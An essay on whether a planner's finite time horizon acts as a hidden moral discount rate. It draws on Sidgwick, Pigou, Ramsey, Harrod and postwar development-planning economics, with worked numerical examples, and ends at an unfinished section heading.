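# Is a finite planning horizon a hidden moral discount rate?

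## What a cutoff, a discount rate and pure time preference are

A planning horizon is the number of steps or years that a planner examines when it compares options. A household may budget to the end of the year, a water company may plan for thirty years, and a chess program may look a dozen moves ahead. In the simplest case, nothing after the horizon enters the comparison. Discounting means counting later costs and benefits for less than earlier ones, and many philosophers and economists think it is a moral mistake to discount people's welfare merely because it comes later. A planner that stops at year T gives year T + 1 a weight of zero, which is a steeper discount than any ordinary percentage, though it may seem not to discount at all because it applies no discount to the years it counts. The same zero weight could reflect a moral judgment about later people, a forecast of how long the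 world will last, or only a concession to limited knowledge and computing power.

### Weights from one step to the next

The discount function, D(t), is the usual tool for comparing such planners. It gives the weight that a planner places now on a unit of welfare t steps from now. The planner scores a plan by multiplying the welfare at each step by D(t) and adding up the results. The weight is 1 for the present and never rises as t increases.

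A hard cutoff at T is the function with D(t) = 1 for every t up to T and D(t) = 0 for every t after it. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes two versions. A fixed-date cutoff, which the paper calls a "fixed lifetime", stays at one calendar date, so the span left to consider shrinks as time passes. A rolling cutoff, which it calls a "constant horizon", is always the same number of steps ahead of the present.

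Exponential discounting multiplies the weight by the same number at every step: D(t) = γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is below 1. With γ = 0.95 the weights run 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on, each 5 percent below the last, and that constant proportion is the discount rate. (Government manuals define the rate slightly differently. The UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* divided by 1.035 for each year and called the rate 3.5 percent, although the weight then falls by about 3.4 percent a year. Nothing below turns on the difference.)

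Economists often model how people actually choose with hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall quickly at first and more slowly later. Its standard form is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), and *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives its rate at time t as k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.1, the rate starts at 10 percent a year and drops to 5 percent by year 10 and 2.5 percent by year 30. The hyperbolic planner gives less weight than the 0.95 planner to the years before about year 24 and more weight to the years after. By year 100, the hyperbolic weight is 0.09 and the exponential weight is 0.006.

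A hard cutoff has no single discount rate. The rate at any moment is −D′(t)/D(t), the speed at which the weight is falling divided by the weight that remains. Before T the weight is constant, so the rate is zero. At T the weight drops instantly from 1 to 0, so the rate is infinite. After T the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Assigning a single rate to a cutoff therefore requires a further assumption.

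### Ten lives in year 5 or a hundred in year 30

Suppose a planner can fund one of two schemes. The first will save 10 lives in year 5, the second 100 lives in year 30. The scores under the three weightings are these, with a last column for a second scheme that saves a billion:

| Weighting | 10 lives in year 5 | 100 lives in year 30 | A billion lives in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff at year 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
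| Exponential, factor 0.95 | 7.7 | 21.5 | about 215 million |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 6.7 | 25 | 250 million |

Both discounters choose to save 100 lives in year 30, while the planner with the cutoff chooses to save 10 in year 5. The exponential planner values 10 lives in year 5 as much as about 36 in year 30, and the hyperbolic planner values them as much as about 27. No number of lives in year 30, even a billion, would equal 10 in year 5 for the planner with the cutoff, because it gives lives in year 30 zero weight.

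In practice, an exponential planner will also pass over lives in year 500, because at a factor of 0.95 a billion of them count for less than a hundredth of one life. Enough lives in year 500 would still outweigh the ten, but it would take about a trillion. Within its twenty years, the cutoff gives lives more weight than the other two weightings do. A life in year 19 counts in full under the cutoff, but for only 0.38 under the exponential. Only the cutoff drops from full weight to zero between year 20 and year 21, while the other two give those years almost the same weight.

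The weightings also differ in how they behave as time passes. A fixed cutoff at year 20 never gives any weight to the people of year 30. A rolling twenty-year cutoff gives those hundred people no weight when the planner first chooses, but full weight from year 10, five years after the chance to save the ten has passed. An exponential planner's relative weights don't shift in this way, because year 30 has 0.95^25, or 0.28, of the weight of year 5 at any earlier date. A hyperbolic planner can reverse its choice. If the later scheme saves 30 lives, it wins at the outset by 7.5 to 6.7, but if the choice is still open in year 5, the ten lives win by 10 to 8.6. Lattimore and Hutter, building on a result of the economist Robert Strotz, prove that among weightings that depend only on distance from the present, the exponential is the only one that rules out such reversals in every environment.

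### What the weight is a weight on

The exponential planner gives year 5 a weight of 0.77. There are several quite different things it might mean by that.

A discount rate might mean that a life saved in year 5 matters about three quarters as much as a life saved today, so that the planner counts ten people saved in year 5 as fewer than eight saved today. This is pure time preference if the date is the only reason for the difference, and the later people are just as certain to exist, just as well off and just as closely related to the planner.

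Or it might hold that all lives matter equally, but that the world has a 23 percent chance of ending before year 5. The score of 7.7 is then an ordinary expected number of lives. The chance that the world ends in a given step is called the hazard rate, and a constant hazard rate produces exactly the exponential weights.

The remaining possibility is a rate that applies to goods directly and to welfare only through them. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal 2021), a review of how governments choose their rates, defines the social discount rate as the rate at which the social value of a small change in consumption declines as the change moves into the future. In its model of a perfect market, the weight on consumption t years ahead is today's price for a claim to one unit at that date. If a claim to a loaf of bread in thirty years costs 0.4 of a loaf now, the discount rate on loaves is about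 3.1 percent a year. That price can arise without anyone caring less about the people living then. They may just be richer, so that one more loaf benefits them less.

Economists usually write the discount rate on goods, r, as the sum of two influences, r = δ + μg, which is called the Ramsey rule. Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer. With μ = 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If consumption per head grows at 2 percent a year, it doubles in about 35 years, so a pound delivered then does half as much good as a pound now, even if δ is zero.

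The UK's official discount rate combines these meanings in one figure. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), commissioned by the Treasury, breaks the long-standing 3.5 percent into 0.5 for pure time preference, 2 for growth and 1 for catastrophic risk. Health projects had a separate rate of 1.5 percent, on the argument that the growth term does not apply to them. People in a richer country get less from another loaf, but they do not get less from staying alive. The hundred lives in year 30 count as 36 at the full rate, 64 at the health rate and 86 with pure time preference alone. Most of the fall from 100 to 36 therefore comes from growth and catastrophic risk, not from thinking later lives less important. An analyst who applied the full rate to lives would have assumed that people get less from staying alive as they grow richer.

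Freeman and Groom nevertheless recommended abolishing the separate health rate and having departments convert health into money year by year, then discount it like everything else. They point out that the answer barely changes if the money value of health rises by 2 percent a year. The growth term moves from the discount rate into the price of health, which leaves the people of year 30 no better or worse off.

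More oddly, Freeman and Groom kept the 1 percent for risk but changed what it stands for. In the old guidance it had covered human extinction, individual mortality and the obsolescence of projects, in unspecified quantities. They made it a premium for the tendency of public projects to pay off most when the economy is doing well anyway, so a figure that had been partly a probability became much closer to a price. (The government has since cut the headline rate to 3 percent, as the University of York (2026) reported in November.) A published discount rate is thus rather weak evidence of anybody's moral views. The philosopher Christian Tarsney goes further for the case of climate change, arguing in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that on both the ethical and the economic justifications, taken separately, a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for what it should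 represent.

A hard cutoff at year 20 can be read in the same three ways. As a judgment of importance, it counts a life in year 20 in full and a life in year 21 not at all. As a probability, it implies that the world is certain to last through year 20 and certain to be gone the year after. As a price, it implies that an extra loaf keeps its full value through year 20 and is worthless from then on. Something like this is true in a few narrow cases, such as when a lease runs out or an operator has scheduled a machine to be switched off. But none of the three is easy to believe as a general view of the future, which is some reason to suspect that many cutoffs were never meant as weights in any of these senses.

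### The standard, the method and the state at the end

Philosophers distinguish a criterion, the standard that makes an act right, from a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose an act. When a doctor follows a checklist in an emergency, the checklist is a decision procedure for meeting the criterion, which is the patient's health.

A cutoff can reflect either a belief that later lives do not count or a lack of useful forecasts. Suppose two planners with a cutoff at year 20 both choose the scheme that saves ten lives, scoring it 10 against 0 for the second scheme. One believes that lives after year 20 do not count. The other believes that they count in full, but has no forecast worth using beyond that date. Both then receive a reliable report that the second scheme will save a hundred people in year 30. The first planner has no reason to reconsider, but the other has made a mistake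 by its own standard and should want to correct it. Its earlier behaviour was as-if discounting, meaning that it looked like discounting although the planner values all times equally.

Writers on artificial agents use both readings, sometimes for the same formula. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a finite horizon m as one where the agent "does not care what happens after" step m, which describes a criterion. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes the rolling cutoff in chess programs as a way to keep the search tree reasonably small, which is a decision procedure. It would be strange to infer from a program's search depth that losing the game one move beyond it doesn't matter.

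In Hutter's chess case, the program also adds a heuristic reward at the last step it examines, a rough estimate of how good the position is from there on. This reward is a terminal value, the worth assigned to the state a plan leads to at the horizon. The plan's score is then the welfare up to T plus the terminal value of the state at T.

Adding a terminal value can change which of the two schemes the planner chooses. Suppose the hundred lives depend on a sea wall that is finished by year 20 and holds back a storm in year 30. Without a terminal value, the finished wall counts for nothing, and the planner funds the scheme that saves ten lives. If the planner values the wall in year 20 at the hundred lives it should later save, or even at thirty to allow for doubt, the planner funds the wall instead. The horizon is twenty years in both cases. Its length therefore does not by itself settle whether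 later people count, because the planner can include their interests in the value of what the plan leaves behind.

### Converting a cutoff into a rate

One simple way to convert a horizon into a discount rate is to find the rate that gives the same total for a constant stream of welfare, one unit a year forever. A cutoff at T years counts T units. An exponential discounter with a continuous rate r, so that D(t) = e^(−rt), counts the integral of e^(−rt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/r. The totals are equal when r = 1/T, so a horizon of 100 years matches a rate of 1 percent, and 20 years matches 5 percent. Jamison and Jamison, in *Characterizing the Amount and Speed of Discounting Procedures*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, use the inverse of the stream's discounted total as their general measure of how much a planner discounts.

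Counting in steps gives much the same result. The weights 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on add up to 20, the same as twenty steps at full weight. Hutter remarks, on similar grounds, that an agent with a factor of 0.95 cannot or will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. Yet the exponential planner in the example, with the same factor, chose the lives in year 30. This is because Hutter's rewards all lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much the distant steps can add in total, while the lives in the example have no such limit.

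Weightings with equal totals can also spread their weight differently over time. The average unit of weight falls in year 50 under the 100-year cutoff and in year 100 under the 1 percent rate. The 1 percent rate also puts 37 percent of the weight beyond year 100, where the cutoff puts none. Jamison and Jamison prove that, for a given total, no weighting concentrates its weight closer to the present than a hard cutoff does. Hyperbolic weights of the form 1/(1 + kt) have an infinite sum, so no finite horizon matches them.

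The match holds only for the constant stream. By the 1/T rule, the cutoff at year 20 corresponds to a continuous rate of 5 percent, but at that rate the two schemes score 7.8 and 22.3, so the planner picks the hundred lives, which the cutoff valued at zero. A steady benefit that begins only in year 100 is worth nothing under a 100-year cutoff but about 37 units at the corresponding rate of 1 percent. If the stream starts now and grows by 1 percent a year, it is worth 172 units under the same cutoff, but its value at 1 percent is infinite. The warming from a single release of greenhouse gas builds up and then fades, so it needs a different conversion.

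## The case against valuing later welfare less, 1874 to 1948

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued against discounting later welfare long before economists had a standard discount function. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) defended utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. A utilitarian must decide whose happiness to count, and Sidgwick asked how far to consider posterity when its interests conflict with those of people now alive. He answered that the date of a person's life "cannot affect the value of his happiness".

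Sidgwick started from a single life. He argued that a prudent person gives next year's happiness the same regard as today's if it is as great and as certain. A week ten years from now may even deserve more regard if the person will be better able to enjoy it by then, but no week deserves more regard just because it comes sooner. Sidgwick then treated universal happiness as made up of lives, much as a life is made up of moments, and concluded that no individual's good matters more than anyone else's.

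The argument is harder to extend from one life to many, because someone who saves for people a century away won't enjoy the result, as someone who saves for old age does. Sidgwick covered this with a separate principle of impartiality between persons, which he admitted a consistent egoist could decline to accept. The case against discounting later generations therefore needs both neutrality between times and impartiality between people, because a planner who is neutral between times might still ignore the people of year 30 as strangers.

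### Sidgwick's exception for uncertainty

Sidgwick held that posterity should concern a utilitarian as much as the living do. He allowed one exception, for the greater uncertainty about how an act will affect future people and whether those people will exist.

Under this exception, whether a finite horizon is objectionable depends on the planner's reason for it. Sidgwick would object to a planner with a cutoff at year 20 who gives year 21 no weight because of its date. He would not object if the planner gave year 21 less weight out of doubt about what the planner's acts will do by then, or about whether anyone will be alive, even though the weights may be identical in both cases.

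Sidgwick's exception is narrow, because his wording covers a discount in proportion to doubt, and a hard cutoff is rarely proportionate. Doubt normally reduces the weight given to later welfare without removing it. If the scheme that would save a hundred lives in year 30 has only an even chance of working, it saves fifty lives in expectation, which is still more than the ten in year 5. A weight of zero is justified only if the planner is sure that nobody will be there or that the scheme will fail, or is so ignorant that possible harms cancel possible benefits.

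### Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod on why people discount

People often choose as if later happiness mattered less than present happiness. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou (1920) attributed this to poor foresight. He observed that nearly everyone prefers a present pleasure to an equal future one, even when the future one is certain. This preference doesn't show that the present pleasure is larger, since the two are equal by assumption. Pigou concluded that our "telescopic faculty is defective", so we see future pleasures as smaller than they are.

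His evidence was that past pleasures also seem smaller the more distant they are. This supports his view less than he supposed. It suggests that distance makes both past and future pleasures seem smaller, but people cannot choose their past, so it doesn't show that this effect determines their choices about the future. His other argument seems better. Someone who gives up consumption this year for more next year frustrates a preference now, but next year the same person will prefer to have the consumption then. The two preferences cancel out, so the larger satisfaction is a clear gain.

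Pigou calculated that someone who discounts future satisfactions, even certain ones, at 5 percent a year will work for a result ten years away only if the effort yields about 1.63 times as much satisfaction as it would today. He called this preference "wholly irrational" and blamed it for overfishing, exhausted soil and the careless mining of coal.

Pigou distinguished this cause of neglect from another, which is that people die. The returns on a long investment often go to somebody else, perhaps somebody the investor hardly cares about. Markets can partly overcome this. If £100 grows at 5 percent a year for fifty years, the first investor can sell the claim after one year for £105, the buyer can resell it a year later, and so on. Each looks only one year ahead, but together they fund a fifty-year project because the resale price is each one's terminal value. Pigou thought this method applied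 very narrowly, and not at all to a landowner planting a private forest.

He therefore made government the trustee of unborn generations. But because future production is uncertain and the human race will eventually die out, he did not want the state to treat equal amounts of wealth now and later as equally important. This is roughly Sidgwick's exception, applied to goods.

The most famous statement of the case is a brief remark by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, calculated how much of its income a nation should save. Among his simplifying assumptions was that he would not discount later enjoyments in comparison with earlier ones. He wrote that such discounting is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", but gave no further argument.

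The Oxford economist Roy Harrod (1948), in *Towards a dynamic economics*, was harsher still, calling pure time preference a "polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Harrod had exchanged letters with Ramsey about the savings model in 1929, and Boianovsky (2015), in *Optimum saving and growth*, a history of Harrod's work on the subject, calls the 1948 book's chapter on saving entirely Ramseyan. But rapacity is a different charge from poor imagination, because a rapacious person takes what others need, while a person with poor foresight makes a mistake, often at their own expense. The word fits a generation that knowingly uses up what its successors will depend on better than it fits somebody who merely fails to save for their own retirement.

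Their views were typical of their profession. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* finds that scepticism about preferring earlier welfare to later welfare traditionally dominated economic thinking, and that economists have only recently given such preferences importance.

### Does the argument reach a hard cutoff?

Put together from Sidgwick's principles and the later diagnoses, the argument runs roughly like this:

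1. A unit of one person's welfare matters as much as an equal unit of anyone else's, unless there is a morally relevant difference between them.
2. A difference in date is not, by itself, morally relevant.
3. So equal and equally certain units of welfare matter equally whenever they occur, and the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

The economist Kenneth Arrow, setting out the case for a zero rate, pointed out that cost-benefit analysis already accepts something like the first premise for people alive at the same time. Why, then, should it stop applying when some of them live later? Most of the dispute is over the second premise. Sidgwick found it as self-evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod offered explanations of why people feel otherwise, but these support the premise only if the feeling has no better source, and later defenders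 of time preference think it has one.

If the argument works against a discount rate of 5 percent, it works more strongly against a cutoff that a planner intends as a moral weight. A cutoff at year 20 gives people's welfare in year 21 no weight, solely because of the date.

But a planner could accept all three lines of argument about what matters and still examine only twenty years. Pigou's saver discounts a future satisfaction that he knows will arrive, whereas a planner without a usable forecast for year 21 has no predicted satisfaction to discount. On the face of it, Ramsey's "weakness of the imagination" describes the saver but not this planner.

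However, limited knowledge of the future is a weaker excuse for ignoring later welfare than it seems. Ramsey's own model used very little information about the distant future. It assumed only that the population would keep the same size and capacity for enjoyment, and that capital would remain useful to it. A planner who knows this much about year 21, and still lets everything run down by year 20, can hardly blame the lack of a detailed forecast, having failed to imagine people there was every reason to expect. Sidgwick made a similar point about calculating the best size of population. He said that such calculations are bound to be rough, but that this is no reason not to make them as accurate as the case allows.

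He also partly defended the short-sighted planner. He thought that people generally do the most good by attending to a limited number of others close to them, and that the standard that makes an act right need not be what they consciously aim at. A short horizon might then be a good method for someone who values all times equally.

In a 1960 exchange with the American economist Robert Solow, Harrod still rejected time preference, but he now wanted to derive the best rate of saving from present conditions alone. As Boianovsky recounts, Solow objected that this works only if the return on capital stays the same however much capital a country accumulates. Otherwise, saving today changes the terms on which later generations can exchange present for future consumption, so the planner has to look ahead. On this view, ignoring the far future is harmless when present choices don't change the options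 available then.

Harrod's 1960 model also had a finite horizon, and the economist Sukhamoy Chakravarty noticed that it left out the value of the equipment remaining at the end. Harrod had condemned discounting later welfare as rapacity, and he seems to have overlooked the matter rather than changed his mind. This is a fairly good sign that a cutoff can get into a plan without anybody deciding that later people count for less.

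### Ramsey's infinite horizon and the Bliss device

Ramsey used neither a discount rate nor a cutoff, and assumed a community that "goes on for ever". Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge, explains the reason for such an assumption in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019). If a planner picks a horizon of T years, the world may not end then, so the planner has to decide how much to leave behind. To justify any particular amount, the planner has to assess what people after T will need, which means planning for the years the horizon was meant to exclude. Ramsey faced the same problem when he considered an individual who lives for T years. He had to specify how much capital the man wanted to leave to his heirs before he could solve the problem.

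If the future is endless and every year brings some positive amount of welfare, the total for almost any plan is infinite, so a planner can't rank plans by their totals. A discount rate would usually make the totals finite, but Ramsey had rejected discounting. He assumed instead that there is a highest rate of enjoyment the economy could ever provide, which he called Bliss. A planner can then add up how far each year falls short of Bliss and choose the plan with the smallest total shortfall.

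In a simple example, Bliss is 8 units of enjoyment a year. Under one plan the community saves hard and enjoys 4 units in the first year, then 6, 7, 7.5 and so on, halving the gap each year. The shortfalls of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on add up to 8. Under an easier plan it enjoys 5, 5, 6.5, 7.25 and so on, and the shortfalls add up to 9. Total enjoyment is infinite under both plans, but the first is better by one unit. A planner with a one-year horizon would choose the easier plan. With a two-year horizon the plans tie at 10 units each, and with any longer horizon the first plan is ahead.

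The method is very demanding. A community that settled for 7.9 units would fall short by 0.1 every year for ever, which adds up to an infinite loss. The method therefore ranks any plan with a finite total shortfall above that outcome, however much hardship the plan requires first.

Ramsey concluded that people should save only part of their income, because saving reduces their enjoyment now. His friend, the economist John Maynard Keynes, showed him a simple way to work out how much to save. If a nation that saves £z a year spends one pound more, it gains the enjoyment that the pound buys but delays its progress towards Bliss by 1/z of a year. The delay loses it 1/z of the gap between Bliss and its present enjoyment. At the best rate of saving, the gain equals the loss, so the amount saved each year multiplied by the enjoyment from an extra pound equals the gap.

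In Ramsey's illustration, a family has £500 a year and Bliss is 8 units of enjoyment. If the family spends £200, it enjoys 3 units, which is 5 short of Bliss, and spending another pound would add about one sixtieth of a unit. Under the rule, the family should save £300, because 300 sixtieths make 5. Ramsey acknowledged that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. He also said that the most serious factor he had left out was the possibility that wars and earthquakes would destroy the savings.

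In *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Attanasio quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who called the device ingenious. It doesn't always work, though. Dasgupta's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a planner who has to divide a cake that never grows or spoils among infinitely many years. Any unequal division could be improved by evening it out, but equal shares would all be zero, the worst possible outcome, so there is no best plan. With a cutoff at year 100, the problem has an easy answer, which is to allot a hundredth of the cake to each year. A planner might adopt the cutoff for that reason alone, without thinking less of the people in year 101, but those people would still get no cake.

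### Where Ramsey himself discounted

Later in the same paper, Ramsey worked out what happens if a community does discount future enjoyment. In his example, enjoyment counts for half as much after one century and a quarter as much after two, a rate of about 0.7 percent a year. He insisted that the rate be constant. If people in 1928 used a higher rate for their first fifty years, they would compare 2000 with 2050 at the lower, long-run rate. People alive in 2000 would use the higher rate for the same comparison, so the two generations would disagree about the same plan.

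So even in the part of the paper where Ramsey tolerated discounting, his condition excludes a rolling cutoff, because the relative weights it gives to different years change over time. A fixed-date cutoff meets the condition, since everyone who plans before that date agrees about which years count.

Ramsey had sounded quite different three years before the paper, in a talk on 28 February 1925 to the Apostles, a secret discussion society at Cambridge. He described a picture of the world drawn in perspective, with people in the foreground and the stars as small as coins, and applied the same perspective to time. The world will eventually cool and everything will die, he said, but "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

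Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, considers three explanations. Ramsey may have changed his mind, or he may have put on his "Sunday-best clothes" for a journal. The third explanation, which the economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggested to Dasgupta, is that the talk expressed a personal discount rate and the paper a public one. Dasgupta finds this entirely convincing. It fits the talk, in which Ramsey described how the world looked to him, not how much a nation should save. But the talk doesn't rule out a change of mind. Pigou had used much the same image of distant things looking small, and took it as evidence of a defect.

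### The reply from economists

Some economists thought the moral verdict was rather easy to pronounce. In *The Economics of Resources or the Resources of Economics*, Solow (1974) remarked that people "in solemn conclave assembled" ought to act as if the discount rate on future welfare were zero. Dasgupta cites the line as an expression of the feeling that Ramsey and Harrod were delivering a Sunday pronouncement. Solow grants that zero is the right rate for people deciding together and in earnest, so his remark does not refute their view, but it does raise a fair doubt about whether anyone would live with the results.

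Dasgupta's own objection is more substantial. Capital is productive, so a unit of output saved today yields more than a unit later, and later generations cannot send the gains back to the savers. Later generations therefore have an advantage before anyone chooses a discount rate. A planner who also gives their welfare full weight may ask poor people to make large sacrifices for much richer descendants. Some discounting might correct this imbalance.

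Dasgupta illustrates this with a simple economy in which investment returns 5 percent a year. The best share of output to save depends on δ, the rate of pure time preference, and on μ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. With δ at 3 percent and μ at 1, the best share is 40 percent. Lowering δ to 0.1 percent raises it to 98 percent, and consumption then doubles about every fourteen years. Dasgupta calls the 98 percent figure outlandish and, like Koopmans, thinks it foolish to adopt a δ near zero without first checking its consequences.

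The check is a good idea, but the result does not clearly count against a zero rate. With δ at zero, the best share in this economy is 1 divided by μ, so it falls to 67 percent when μ is 1.5 and to 33 percent when μ is 3. A planner who worries about poor people sacrificing for rich ones can raise μ, which favours the poor wherever they are in time. A higher δ favours earlier people even if they are richer, which they might well be. In a model by Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, where production depends on exhaustible resources, any positive δ makes consumption decline towards zero in the long run.

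The productivity of capital is a poor defence of a hard cutoff. Capital can benefit later generations only if earlier ones leave some of it behind, and a planner that gives no weight to anything after year T, including any remaining capital, has no reason to leave any.

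## Finite savings plans and what they leave at the end, 1950s to 2026

After the Second World War, many governments drew up national plans for saving and investment, and economists had to turn Ramsey's theory into figures. They often stopped their models at some year T. If a model counts only what people consume up to T, its best plan uses up the country's capital in the final years. To prevent this, planners usually required that some capital remain at the end.

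### Why planners stopped at year T

Sukhamoy Chakravarty agreed in theory that a nation's plan should have no last year. But for applied work he thought a finite horizon with a required final stock of capital "the most acceptable", according to Dutta's (1991) survey in his memory, *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan*. Planners know little about the technology and tastes of the distant future, and Chakravarty thought political considerations also favoured a limited span, but neither reason implies that people living after the plan ends matter less.

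A required final stock also changes what it means to ignore those people. Tjalling Koopmans, in a 1965 paper for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, pointed out that in his growth models the capital stock is the only link between the past and the future. If every plan under comparison hands over the same stock at T, people after T have the same opportunities under all of them. The planner can then leave them out of the comparison without harming them, much as a family comparing holidays can ignore the rent. (Real countries also hand over forests, debts and a climate, so a real plan would have to fix more than capital.)

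The plan then provides for people after its end date, T, only through the capital stock it is required to leave. Groth (2017), in *Optimal capital accumulation*, a chapter of lecture notes, shows that the best plan leaves exactly the required amount, because people before T could have consumed anything more. It therefore leaves no capital if the planner doesn't require any.

A savings plan need not leave any equipment at the end if nobody will be alive to use it. Chakravarty (1960), in *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program*, noted that Harrod's model of that year assumed an "atomic explosion" would end the world at some distant date. Harrod therefore had a reason for giving leftover equipment no value and did not simply overlook it.

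### How much to leave

Unless an explosion ends the world at T, the planner has to choose how much equipment to leave. Chakravarty argued that the value of this equipment has no clear meaning unless the planner considers what happens afterwards. If the plan doesn't extend beyond T, the amount it leaves is therefore arbitrary. Moving the end date later raises the same problem again, and this regress led Ramsey to assume an endless future.

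Suppose a planner has a 100-kilo cake that never grows or spoils, and counts each of the next twenty years equally. The best plan is to eat 5 kilos a year and leave nothing at the end. For a stock K and a horizon of T years, the planner eats K/T a year.

Suppose the planner wants to leave some cake for year 21. To treat the next twenty years like the first twenty, the planner must leave 50 kilos. Including everyone up to year 100 requires leaving 80, and including everyone for a thousand years requires 98. Choosing how much to leave is therefore the same as choosing a longer horizon. With no last year, the planner would have to leave the whole cake every year, so no best plan exists.

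Working planners used rules of thumb. *Terminal-Year Investment In Finite-Horizon Planning Models*, a note in the *Pakistan Development Review*, reports that the most common was to set investment in the final year as some function of that year's output. Without such a rule, final-year investment has no purpose in the model, because it only creates capacity for years that do not count. The note compares it to "last rites for an atheist" and describes the functions in use as varied and arbitrary. The choice of function strongly affected both the final-year figures and whether the plan looked feasible.

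How a plan treats its end can also affect what a country builds. Chakravarty (1980), in *Relevance of Growth Models to Development Planning*, reviewed a model by the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis in which investment goes either to factories that make consumer goods or to factories that make machines. Investing more in machine factories now allows more consumption later. A plan that ends early and places no value on what comes afterwards will favour consumer-goods factories, and in its last years new machine factories will add nothing to the consumption it counts.

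Even with this regress, some amounts are better than others. A planner who cares about every year equally can't say whether 50, 80 or 98 kilos is right, but can be sure that zero is wrong if people will be alive in year 21. A rough figure is better than none, just as it is for a chess program that must evaluate the position where its search stops.

### When the first steps hardly depend on T

Sometimes the choice of T matters very little. If the best plan for fifty years starts the same way as the best plan for five hundred, a planner can begin now and settle the rest later. Economists call such results turnpike theorems, after an American word for a motorway. In Groth's version, the best long plan moves the economy close to a particular level of capital and keeps it there for most of the time, wherever it starts and whatever final stock the planner requires. Groth compares this to driving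 between two Danish towns, where the motorway is longer than the coast road but faster.

Nakano and Nishimura (2026), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, give a formula that covers both a turnpike economy and the cake. Each generation inherits some capital, uses all of it to produce output, eats part of the output and leaves the rest as capital for the next. An extra unit of consumption does half as much good for a generation that is twice as rich. If the plan covers T generations and counts them equally, the first should eat this share of its output:

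1 / (1 + θ + θ² + … + θ^(T−1))

Here θ measures how strongly output responds to capital. If θ is 0.3, 10 percent more capital yields about 3 percent more output. If θ is 1, it yields 10 percent more, and the cake is the case where θ is 1 and nothing grows. The formula gives these shares for the first generation:

| Generations in the plan | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 1 (includes the cake) |
|---|---|---|---|
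| 2 | 76.9% | 52.6% | 50% |
| 5 | 70.2% | 24.4% | 20% |
| 20 | 70.0% | 11.4% | 5% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 1% |
| No end | 70.0% | 10.0% | no best plan |

When θ is 0.3, a planner who looks five generations ahead starts almost the same way as one with an infinite horizon. When θ is 0.9, the plan must be much longer to come as close. In the cake problem, doubling the length of the plan always halves the first slice. The first slices of two very long plans are close in absolute size only because both are near zero.

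Diminishing returns, which occur when θ is below 1, remove this dependence on T, but growth alone does not. If θ is 1, the last column of the table stays the same even when capital doubles in every generation. If θ is 0.3 and the first generation leaves 10 percent more capital, while later ones keep to the same saving rates, the next generation has about 3 percent more output, the one after has 0.9 percent more, and the one after that less than 0.3 percent. The first generation can therefore do very little for the tenth, so a planner who ignores the tenth makes almost no mistake. With a cake, by contrast, each kilo eaten today leaves one kilo less for people in the distant future.

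But the turnpike theorem only shows that a planner doesn't need to know T at the start of a plan. The last generation in this model eats all its output unless the planner requires a final stock, and with no capital the next generation can produce nothing. A planner with a fixed end date eventually reaches that last generation, even if θ is 0.3. A rolling cutoff avoids this because the planner makes a new plan in each generation and never carries out the last steps of any of them. If each plan covers five generations, each generation eats 70.2 percent of its output instead of 70.0, which hardly affects later people.

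A rolling cutoff protects later people much less when they depend on a cake. With a twenty-year horizon, the planner eats a twentieth of whatever remains each year, so the slices are 5 kilos, 4.75, 4.51 and so on. People in year 21 get about 1.8 kilos and people in year 101 about 30 grams. In Nakano and Nishimura's model, a planner with no horizon but a discount factor of 0.95 would eat the same slices. The twenty-year planner therefore acts as if discounting at 5 percent a year, despite thinking that all years matter equally.

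In some cases, a long cutoff treats distant people better than a low discount rate would. Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, considers a renewable resource such as a forest, which people value both for its timber and for itself. As T grows, the best equal-weight plans keep welfare near its highest sustainable level for more and more of the time. A planner with a constant positive discount rate settles on a smaller forest and lower welfare. The equal-weight plans run the forest down to nothing at T, so their advantage again depends on making a new plan before then.

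Turnpike results are also less reliable when an economy has several goods. Dutta gives an example in which a planner must turn the whole initial stock into either of two goods. People want the first good in odd years and the second in even years, and consumption is worth a little more each year, so it is best to delay consumption until the last year. If the last year, T, is odd, the planner should make only the first good, and if it is even, only the second. Adding one year therefore reverses the first decision, however long the plan is.

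Dutta also proves, more reassuringly, that if technology and tastes eventually settle down and the economy meets some standard conditions, average welfare per period is nearly the same for all long horizons, even when the plans differ. This is fairly weak comfort for anyone in particular, since ruining one generation would barely change an average over a thousand years.

*Sufficient Conditions for Optimality in an Infinite Horizon Development Plan* (*Econometrica*, 1970) gives conditions, described in its abstract as restrictive, under which a T-period plan is identical to the first T periods of an infinite-horizon plan. When these conditions are not met, planners can test their model by lengthening T and checking whether the first steps change.

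### Does an endless future force a planner to discount?

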